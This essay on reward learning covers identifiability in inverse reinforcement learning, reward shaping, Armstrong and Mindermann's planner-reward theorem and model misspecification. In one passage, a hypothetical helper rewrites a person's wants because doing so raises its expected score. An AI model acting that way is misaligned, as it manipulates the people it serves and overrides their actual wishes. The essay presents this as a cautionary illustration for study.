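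No choice between such offers can decide between these accounts. Let v(x) be the value of x dollars in a dry year, and take any offer of x dollars if the rains are heavy and y dollars if they are light. On the account with equal probabilities and unequal stakes, its expected utility is

½ · 2v(x) + ½ · v(y) = v(x) + ½v(y).

With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and equal stakes, it is

⅔ · v(x) + ⅓ · v(y) = ⅔ [v(x) + ½v(y)].

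The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so both accounts rank all offers in the same way.

Showing her more evidence may not help the observer. Suppose she reads a barometer, and the reading doubles her odds of heavy rain. If her odds were 1 to 1, they become 2 to 1, and the doubled stakes bring the ratio to 4 to 1. If her odds were already 2 to 1, they become 4 to 1, and equal stakes leave the ratio there. Her choices change by the same amount in both cases.

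The difference matters to anyone acting on her behalf. If they know that the true chance of heavy rain is one half, they should give a dollar in a wet year twice the weight of a dollar in a dry year under one account, and the same weight under the other.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. Its axioms rule out some ways values might depend on the state of the world. For instance, nobody may prefer an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains but reverse that preference when it doesn't, so the observer has to redescribe the prizes as something like "staying dry". But a woman for whom every prize matters twice as much in a wet year breaks none of the axioms. Savage gets a single set of probabilities only by assuming that one utility function applies in every state, so his theory would assign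 this woman a probability of 2/3 for a wet year even if she believed it was 1/2.

Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. He imagined a man whose beloved wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather win 100 dollars if she survives than win it on the toss of a coin, because without her the money would mean little to him. An observer who applied Savage's theory would conclude that the man thinks she will probably survive.

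Someone who defines both beliefs and values by choices can accept this conclusion and say that the man's probability simply is above one half. For anyone else, the example is strong evidence against the claim that a complete record of decisions would identify a person's values, because two people could make the same choice from every set of options while differing in both their expectations and their values.

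Economists usually get round the problem by assuming either people's beliefs or their values. According to Rawat and Rust, a common assumption is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Sometimes researchers can assume the values instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming that they do, and restricting the form of their beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought their choice of serve affected their chances.

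### The village or the move?

Decisions over time add another ambiguity, because an action may be attractive for its immediate effects or for where it leads. Suppose a man lives in either a city or a village and decides each month whether to stay or move. His discount factor β is 0.9. Two accounts of his values could explain his choices. In the first, a month in the village is worth 2 to him, a month in the city is worth 1, and moving subtracts 1. In the second, staying put is worth 1 in either place, but he loves moving to the village and hates moving away from it.

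| Where he is and what he does | Reward if he prefers village life | Total | Reward if he loves the move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stays | 1 | 17.2 | 1 | 17.2 |
| City, moves to the village | 0 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Village, stays | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Village, moves to the city | 1 | 17.2 | −9 | 7.2 |

Each total is this month's reward plus 0.9 times the best total available next month. For example, moving to the village totals 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 on the first account and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 on the second. On both accounts, moving beats staying by 0.8 when he is in the city, and staying beats moving by 2.8 when he is in the village. He therefore makes the same choices whichever account is true.

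The second set of rewards comes from a general recipe that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, called *reward shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. The best policy stays the same. In the table, the city has a potential of 0 and the village a potential of 10. Moving to the village therefore gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, while staying there loses 10 and gains 9, which turns its reward of 2 into 1.

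The recipe works because the additions cancel over time. When the man moves to the village, he gains β times its potential. A month later he loses the whole potential, but that loss is discounted by β today, so it cancels the gain. The additions from today onwards therefore sum to −Φ of his starting place, which is the same whatever he chooses to do.

The same cancellation happens if he chooses according to the logit formula. Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and also sets out the converse, that two rewards must differ by some potential if they produce the same logit probabilities in the same environment with the same β. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this converse for economists' models in 2002. The man's values consist of four rewards, but his choices give only two probabilities, one for each place, so two numbers are free.

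If the decision-maker always takes the best action, the observer learns even less, because he sees which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward that is the same for every action then fits any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal.

### A reward that copies the choices

Cao and colleagues also give a formula for every reward that fits a person's logit probabilities. Assign any number v(s) to each state, to stand for how good it is to be there. Exactly one reward then produces both those numbers and the observed choices:

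r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − β·E[v(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and the scale of the unrecorded influences is 1. The choices place no restriction on v. Setting it to 0 everywhere leaves log π(a | s), so the logarithm of the choice probabilities is itself a reward that fits perfectly.

Suppose that in the city the man moves in 70 percent of months and stays in 30 percent. This reward gives moving ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and staying ln 0.3, or about −1.20. The logit formula exponentiates these rewards, which returns 0.7 and 0.3, and divides each by their sum, which is 1. In this model, the value of being in a place is the logarithm of that sum. The probabilities sum to 1 in every place, so every place has a value of 0 and the future never affects his choice.

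So the reward describes a man who moves because he likes moving, with no thought of where he will live. It also implies that he would behave the same way whatever his actions led to. If the only road to the village closed for good, he would still set out in 70 percent of months. An observer who adopts this reward has only restated the man's behaviour in another notation. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume that the person being observed is equally short-sighted.

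### How patient is she?

The formula works for any discount factor β that is at least 0 and less than 1, so an observer can't tell from the choices how much a person cares about the future. When the woman usually waited until June for a sponsor to double her gift, the observer assumed a β of 0.95 and put the reward for each dollar reaching the charity at 0.1. If he had assumed a β of 0.6, he would have put the reward at 0.45. Her choices fit both a patient person who cares moderately about the charity and an impatient person who cares four and a half times as much.

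A second sponsor could help the observer tell the patient woman from the impatient one. If he triples her gift, the patient woman should wait in about 86 percent of cases and the impatient one in about 97 percent. But this test assumes that she gets nothing from holding the money and that every dollar the charity receives counts equally. If the observer lets the rewards take any form, any β can fit both months.

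Rawat and Rust report that researchers often treat the discount factor, β, as known. They cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who showed that an observer can infer β from choices if people's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. An observer who doesn't assume a value for β therefore has to assume something about the rewards instead.

### Options she never noticed

All these calculations assume that people know about the options they pass over. Suppose the woman gives through a website that lists forty charities, and chooses one from the top of the page. The observer learns nothing from her choice about her opinion of the charities she didn't scroll down to see. If the observer sets no limit on what she may have overlooked, every ranking fits every record, because she may have noticed only the options she took.

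To learn a person's preferences from her choices, an observer has to assume some limit on what she can overlook. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assumed that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose a woman picks a malaria charity from a page that also lists an eye clinic and a well-digging project. When the well-digging project is removed, she picks the eye clinic. She must have noticed the project, since otherwise its removal would have made no difference. Because she noticed it and still chose the malaria charity, she prefers the malaria charity to the well-digging project.

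A standard consistency test would count these two choices as a contradiction. The observer still can't tell from them whether she prefers the malaria charity or the eye clinic, because she may have missed the clinic on the longer page or the malaria charity on the shorter one. The assumption can also fail, for instance if she is more likely to read a shorter page to the end.

### Watching in a second environment

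The man who prefers village life and the man who loves moving there would behave differently if the village began to allocate its houses by lottery. Suppose each man can apply every month from the city, and applying has the same reward as moving had before, but only one application in twenty succeeds. The man who prefers village life stays in the city without applying, because his total reward is 10 if he stays and 9.45 if he applies. The man who loves moving applies every month, and when he gets a house, he moves straight back to the city so that he can apply again.

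Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An observer who sees choices made under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to an added constant. Two different discount factors may also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets "sufficiently different" environments as ones where shaping the reward in each can't produce the same result. The housing lottery meets this condition.

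The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the person's state and action. If the man's pleasure came from *arriving* in the village, a failed application would give him none, and both accounts would again predict the same choices. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping of this kind preserves the best policy regardless of where the actions lead. The predictions would still differ if his patience changed. With a discount factor of 0.4, the man who prefers village life would no longer find moving worth the trouble, but the man who loves arriving would still go.

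Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the observer can study one person instead of two if that person's environment changes and she adapts to it. Her values must stay the same, however, and a change large enough to be informative, such as moving to a new country or losing a job, might well alter them. A smaller change is less likely to alter her values, but it is also less informative. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

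Economists with data from only one environment often fix the reward of one action in each state. They can then recover all the other rewards. Kang gives the example of a well-known study of bus maintenance, which took the cost of a new engine as given. Kang describes fixing these rewards as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The man in the table shows how both can be right. An observer might assume, for convenience, that staying put is worth 1 everywhere. That would lead to the second account, which predicts the man's moves perfectly until the housing lottery begins.

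### What uncertain decisions reveal

Observers can also learn more by choosing which decisions to watch. Nobody quarantines a traveller who certainly doesn't have a disease, so observers can't learn from that decision how someone weighs public health against freedom. They might learn this from a decision about a traveller with a few symptoms. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove this formally for *inverse decision theory*, which uses a series of separate yes-or-no decisions to infer how bad someone considers different mistakes.

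The main example is an emergency room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. One number, c, is enough to describe the values behind her decisions. She can treat or not treat a patient who is or isn't having a heart attack, and each of these four outcomes can have its own loss. But harm that a patient suffers whatever she does can't affect her decision, and only the relative size of the remaining losses matters. We can therefore assign a loss of c to treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c to not treating one who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c if she treats and q(1 − c) if she doesn't, so she should treat whenever q is at least c.

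Suppose a doctor treats patients for a heart attack when their risk of having one is above a threshold, c. If she treats patients whose risk is 12 percent but not those whose risk is 8 percent, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.1, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if every patient's risk were either 0 or 100 percent, she would make the same decisions with any c between 0 and 1, and an observer could not determine c from any number of them.

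Laidlaw and Russell also calculated how many decisions are enough. To find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs at most

ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely the patients' risks cluster around c. If their risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and about 370 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95 percent probability. If a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, he needs about 3,700. No method can do much better in general.

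The approach can also work when the doctor ignores some measurements. For example, she might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, he needs about as many decisions as before, because he can calculate the risk given those two measurements alone. If he doesn't know which measurements she ignores, he may still find c under further conditions, but the number of decisions he needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

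Even with these results, different combinations of beliefs and values can still explain the same choices. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know how likely each kind of patient is to be having a heart attack. Suppose the doctor starts treating at a true risk of 10 percent but wrongly believes that the risk is 20 percent. Her c is then 0.2, which means she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who assumes that she judges the risk correctly will conclude that she considers it nine times as bad.

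### When the ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the changes to a reward that can't be detected from a given source of data with the changes that make no difference to a given use. If none of the undetectable changes affects that use, the observer can pick any reward that fits the data.

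Either account is good enough to predict what the man in the table will do in his present circumstances. Both also work in some new circumstances. Suppose the village starts paying residents an allowance worth 0.5 a month to him. If we add 0.5 to both village rewards in each account, the accounts still differ by the same potential, so they still predict the same moves. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), among others, who show that important classes of predictions don't depend on which of the fitting accounts we use.

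The accounts differ when the consequences of his actions change, as they did with the housing lottery, and they also differ on what would be good for him. Suppose a friend offers to have him and his belongings carried to the village overnight while he sleeps. If he prefers village life, he gains, because the total is 20 in the village and 18 in the city. But if he loves the move itself, he misses the part he enjoys and ends up worse off, with a total of 10 in the village instead of 18 in the city. Even a friend who had watched him move to the village many times wouldn't know whether the offer would benefit him.

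### Choosing for the worst case

Sometimes an observer has to act before he can collect more evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the observed choices and treat it as the true one. They propose working out how badly each possible action could turn out under any reward that fits, then taking the action whose worst result is least bad. The observer can also use the size of that worst result to judge how far to trust his choice.

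In one example of the method, a simulated person, Alice, travels along a road with balls, squares and triangles on it. Her true values for the three items are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the program isn't given these numbers. It has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. The program has six pieces of information about her preferences, including one demonstration and several comparisons. The rewards that fit all six give answers from −0.62 to 1.02.

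The program chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Even the midpoint's guarantee is weak. The range includes negative numbers, so the six pieces of information don't determine which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli accept that in such cases the observer must gather more evidence or make do with a weaker guarantee.

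They plan for the worst case because they assume the observer doesn't know which of the fitting rewards are more likely. An observer who knew this could give the likelier ones more weight and would usually do better. But he would have to learn it from something other than Alice's six answers, because those fit every reward in the set.

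## Can values be told apart from mistakes?

Suppose the woman gives 30 dollars in months when the charity sends her a reminder, and nothing in other months. Most people would guess that she cares about the children but forgets. An observer who assumes that she never makes mistakes has to conclude that she wants to give only when someone reminds her. If he drops that assumption, he has to infer from her behavior alone both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

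### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, the process that turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes her skill, her forgetfulness and all her biases. The pair fits her conduct if

p(R) = π,

where π is the policy the observer sees. Many pairs fit the woman's policy, including these four.

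| Account | Reward for giving or keeping, if reminded | Reward for giving or keeping, if not reminded | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares but forgets | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | Takes the higher reward if reminded, otherwise keeps the money |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | Always takes the higher reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | Gives if reminded, otherwise keeps the money, whatever the rewards |
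| She wants the opposite | −1 or 0 | −1 or 0 | Takes the lower reward if reminded, otherwise keeps the money |

A friend who wants to help her might offer to send the money whenever the charity forgets to remind her. She would be grateful if the "cares but forgets" account is true and indifferent if she wants nothing. On the other two accounts, the friend would be working against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This is true because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. An observer therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

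Acting cautiously gives the friend only limited protection. Suppose he must either send 30 dollars for her or keep it, and she could value either choice anywhere from −1 to 1. The worst possible mistake would leave her 2 worse off. If he tosses a coin, the expected loss is at most 1, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the helper does, his loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

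### Why more watching does not help

The observer could use the housing lottery to tell apart the man who prefers village life and the man who loves moving, because the observer assumed that each man would do what was best for him in both environments. Without this assumption, the observer can treat any surprising choice in the second environment as a mistake.

Suppose he offers the woman a standing order and she signs it. This seems to support the account on which she cares but forgets, though he can extend the other accounts to fit it too. Perhaps she enjoys signing standing orders, or perhaps she wants the opposite and has made another mistake. He can refute a specific account that predicts what she will do with the form, but there will always be other accounts with the same rewards and a different planner.

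Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The four accounts still fit that policy, so watching her further would not help him choose among them.

### The agent with two buttons

Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem with a simple agent called H. H can press button B(0) or B(1), and an outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn and switches to the other button whenever the outsider presses X. It shuts off after a fixed number of turns.

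Suppose H runs for ten turns, and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. Armstrong considers three reward functions:

- If H wants to press B(0), it scores 4 out of a possible 10. Pressing X was like coercive brain surgery, which made H act against its own wishes.
- If H wants to press B(1), it scores 6 out of 10. Pressing X released it from something like an annoying social obligation.
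- If H wants B(0) until someone presses X and B(1) afterwards, it scores 10 out of 10. Pressing X changed what H enjoys.

The observer knows H's complete algorithm here but cannot tell from it which description is right. Only the last description makes H fully rational, so an observer who assumes rationality will choose it. But he would then have to say that a man whose behavior changes after brain surgery has simply acquired new tastes.

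Some readers replied that H has no values at all. One asked what the values of a retractable pen are, since it also behaves differently after someone presses a button. Another pointed out that a thermostat has more claim to a goal than H does. Armstrong answered that H was an example, not a proof, and that many human values also shift with influences that may or may not be relevant to them. He also mentioned a chess program that strongly avoids losing its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates what a bishop is worth. This is a better example because few people would deny that a chess program has some kind of goal.

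The difference between a new taste and an overridden one matters most to someone who can press X. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a helper who can leave a person alone or turn her into an expert pursuer of some other reward. He is 99 percent sure that her original wants would still be the right standard after the change. If he leaves her alone, she scores 10 by that standard. If he changes her, she scores 9.8 by the old standard but 100 by the new one, because her new wants are so easy to satisfy. The expected score from changing her is 0.99 × 9.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.7, which is higher than 10, so he changes her.

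### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

"She cares but forgets" sounds simpler than "she wants the opposite and gives by mistake". Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the facts, and Armstrong at first thought this might solve the problem. He and Mindermann measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

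Suppose the simplest pair that fits the woman's policy has a program 1,000,000 bits long. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" turns this into a program for the policy. Adding a second short instruction, "reward whatever this policy does, and always take the highest reward", gives the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does. If the two instructions take 500 bits together, this account needs at most 1,000,500 bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair, whatever that is. The same reasoning works for the account on which she wants nothing.

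An account on which she wants the opposite is even easier to construct. The program puts a minus sign in front of the reward, and the planner reverses the sign again before it chooses. This adds very little to any program, so simplicity gives the observer almost no reason to think she loves the children rather than hates them.

The argument so far shows only that the strange accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are considerably more complex. If so, a preference for simplicity would make the inference worse by favoring the strange accounts. Under the usual formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an account's initial probability, and no observation could offset this because all the accounts predict the same conduct.

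Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with examples of how much detail a sensible account must contain. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of their values has to include how much this influence, called *anchoring*, distorted each offer, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible account contains information about whoever is judging, in addition to everything in the policy.

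This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. It shows that an observer needs a lot of extra information to reach one *particular* sensible account, such as the one her sister would give. But the observer might be content with any sensible account, and if there are many, the simplest might need little extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann describe most of their case for the conjecture as qualitative, and say that a precise definition of "sensible" would probably solve the original problem.

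### What the theorem assumes

The simplicity argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible account and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions such as "reverse the sign" are short. Most real programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

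Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. If an observer counted running time as well as program length, he would barely penalise the account on which she wants nothing, because its program takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Looking for the simplest reward alone would favour one that is always 0, and looking for the simplest planner alone would favour one that always takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the strange accounts above, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

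Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer can infer values only with what they call *normative assumptions*, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that he can't get these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be only from what is. Their theorem still allows him to predict what she will do, since every account that fits predicts the same conduct.

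It does count heavily against the claim that a complete record of decisions would identify a person's values, at least if that person can make mistakes. Someone who thinks values are just patterns in decisions can reply that there is no further fact to identify. But they then have trouble explaining what makes it true that the woman *forgot*, because "wants to give only when reminded" fits the pattern equally well.

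The theorem also concerns only what people do, and two people may do the same thing by different methods. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has four tens. That is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. She stays in the hand. Either she wants to win his money and has calculated that she probably will, or she wants to lose to flatter him and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we might find that the program estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are above one half, which would suggest she wants the money.

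This only works if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a human brain has such a label, so an observer would first have to work out what each part represents. He could also watch her play when she knows her opponent's cards, but he would then be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### When the model of the person is nearly right

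In practice, observers do assume something about the planner, usually that people take the best available option apart from random slips, as in the logit formula. This assumption is false, so what matters is how much harm it does. A model is *misspecified* if the truth isn't among the possibilities it allows. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways misspecification can mislead inverse reinforcement learning.

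An observer may be wrong about what a person knows, as with Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, want its side effects or have picked up the wrong pill. A program that studies a man's typing and sees him reset his passwords every week might infer that he likes resetting them.

The observer may also be wrong about what a person can do, or about whether her behavior was an action at all. If he thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, he will infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that classifies this as an action will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. That classification assumes an answer to a disputed question about the mind, which the software's data can't settle.

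Steinhardt and Evans also tested the effect of *hyperbolic discounting*, the known human tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present. They imagined someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing, but real people often behave differently because of this tendency.

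For example, suppose she divides the value of everything good or bad by one plus the number of days until it happens. Before this discounting, the work is always worth −1 to her and the finished paper is always worth 5, which she gets three days after doing the work. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25. Working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the last day she can't wait any longer, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

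Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to a simulated record of this kind. One assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her valuing the paper less than avoiding the work. When she finished on the last day, it treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. The other model allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

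Checking a model's predictions doesn't always reveal that it is wrong about a person's values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 percent of days. A model that has her goal right but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily be less accurate. An observer who picks the more accurate model would then be wrong about her values.

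### How far a small error can spread

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead an observer, but a slightly wrong model might mislead him only slightly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best action has no guarantee of inferring their values correctly if they deviate from this in any way.

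The logit model does better, since it still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes her best actions more often than any others. Suppose the woman wants to give every month. If she forgets in 4 months out of 10, the observer will rightly conclude that she would rather give, but if she forgets in 6, he will wrongly conclude that she would rather keep the money. To rank *all* policies correctly, however, the observer needs the logit formula to be right in every respect except the amount of noise.

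None of the standard models gives any guarantee if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the results of the person's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even if he is only slightly wrong, the inferred reward may not lead to similar behaviour, though they had suggested two years earlier that it presumably would. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, he can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. The same is true if he is wrong about the probable results of actions.

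For example, suppose the man who moves between the city and the village prefers village life by 1 a month and has a monthly discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer can't tell a reward from a shaped version of it, so the reward he infers may include shaping with a potential of −1,000 for the village. If the discount factor were 0.9, the shaping terms would cancel over time. At 0.89, a hundredth of the potential is left over, which is a loss of 10 for every month that ends in the village. This outweighs the man's preference for the village, so a friend who planned for him with this reward and his true discount factor would keep him in the city.

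Small errors in the record of choices can also lead an observer to infer the wrong values. Suppose one woman slightly prefers giving to keeping and gives 50.1 percent of the time, while another slightly prefers keeping and gives 49.9 percent of the time. They behave almost identically but rank the two options in opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has cases like this, so an observer who is even slightly wrong about the percentages has no guarantee of inferring the right ranking.

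These are worst cases. The two women barely care which option they get, and the distance between rewards doesn't reflect how much anyone cares. The village example needs a potential of 1,000 in a problem where the other rewards are about 1 or 2, so an observer who ruled out such extreme rewards would be safer. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but warn that the observer must be sure not to exclude the true one. The theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a good inference, but they don't establish how often an observer using one will make a bad inference.

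### Modelling the mistakes

The most direct remedy is to include known mistakes in the model, as Steinhardt and Evans did with procrastination. Other researchers have modelled false beliefs, short-sighted planning and attitudes to risk. This works when the observer guesses the right kind of mistake. But psychologists have described hundreds of biases, and people show many of them at once. An observer who leaves out a bias may attribute its effects to the person's values.

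An observer who allows for more biases, such as forgetfulness, temptation and confusion, can explain almost any choice as a lapse, so he learns less about values from each one. If he allowed for every possible planner, the theorem would apply again.

### Trusting some choices more than others

Alternatively, the observer can assume that some choices are reliable and use them to interpret the rest. For example, he might trust decisions people make after thinking for a long time or getting expert advice. If the woman spent a weekend studying charities before she decided to give 30 dollars a month, he could treat that decision as showing what she wants and the missed months as lapses.

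A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed assuming only that people learn. For example, a toddler can put either a cupcake or a cricket in her mouth. Her choice on the first day proves little. If she reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth time, an observer can infer that she prefers it, or something that follows from eating it. The observer can also begin to treat her smiles and tears as evidence, because smiles regularly follow the choices that become more common and tears follow the ones that become less common.

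This seems reasonable for cupcakes, but people also choose cigarettes more often with practice, and many smokers say they wish they had never started. The observer could say that addiction doesn't count as learning, but that adds another assumption about which choices to trust. Trusting reflection has a similar problem, since people can reflect for a long time and still deceive themselves. In each case, the observer has to decide which choices are reliable before he can learn anything from them.

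### Learning from labelled cases

An observer who already knew what a large number of people wanted could learn how wants show in behaviour without a theory of human error. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply this idea by training a neural network on many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and the other uses that summary to predict the reward of any situation. Training reduces the average squared error of the predictions. The network can then infer the rewards behind new behaviour.

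Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the average true reward among cases with the same behaviour. Suppose the collection includes 100 people who give only when reminded. For 80 of them, a gift without a reminder would have been worth 1, because they had forgotten, and for the other 20 it would have been worth −1. The network will predict 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A helper who acts on this prediction will send the money every time and be wrong for one person in five, but nobody could do better from this behaviour alone.

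The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 tasks with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled situations each. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the recordings showed it only reaching towards the destination. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the recordings made no progress. The method also coped well with consistent errors, such as reaching for a point displaced from the target, because it could use the labels to learn to correct for the displacement. An observer with labels could recognise someone who always does the opposite of what she wants in the same way.

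The method did much worse with less data. On a harder version of the recordings, in which the arm circled around the wrong place, robots doing the pick-up task closed 78 percent of the distance with the full data but only 2 percent with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task. When the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might reach, the robot sometimes went to places where the network wrongly predicted a high reward.

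### Where do the labels come from?

In these experiments, the researchers knew the true rewards because they had written them into the simulator, but nobody has a list of people's true rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues describe estimating the labels as an important open problem, and suggest using occasional ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions.

But rating is also a behavior, and a person can rate carelessly or to please whoever asks. To turn ratings into labels, the observer needs to know how they relate to what she wants, which is the kind of link he was trying to learn. The labels may still be useful, because judging when people rate honestly might be easier than modeling every mistake they make with money.

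Some labels need only assumptions that nearly everyone accepts. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Researchers can also give volunteers a goal and pay them for reaching it, which gives the researchers a good idea of what the volunteers want. However, the method's guarantee holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. People may not forget an experimenter's errand in the same way that they forget a cause they care about.

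The observer could also ask the woman's friends whether she forgot or didn't want to give. A network trained on their answers would learn to judge people as her friends do, including any mistakes they make about her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in such judgements, even though the theorem applies to people too. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

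## How do people read one another's values?

If the woman gives only when the charity reminds her, then her sister, her neighbour and a stranger who saw her bank statements would probably all say that she cares about the children but forgets. She would probably agree. They would also expect her to welcome a standing order. People make such judgements every day from very little behaviour, and they often agree. This seems to refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour can't determine what someone wants without assumptions about how they pursue it.

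### A shared way of interpreting people

Armstrong answers this objection in *Is my result wrong*. He suggests that people have, roughly speaking, an empathy module, E, which turns someone's behaviour into an estimate of what she wants, and a prediction module, P, which turns that estimate into a forecast. Because these modules evolved, they differ little from one person to the next. If h is the history of the woman's behaviour in ordinary circumstances, her sister and her neighbour will reach similar estimates:

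E_sister(h) ≈ E_neighbour(h).

The woman can also apply her own module to herself. She has a fuller history, h′, which includes deliberations that nobody else can observe, but her estimate is again similar:

E_woman(h′) ≈ E_sister(h).

On this account, the theorem is compatible with people's everyday skill at reading one another's values. Observers can infer values from behaviour, but only by relying on assumptions they share and rarely notice.

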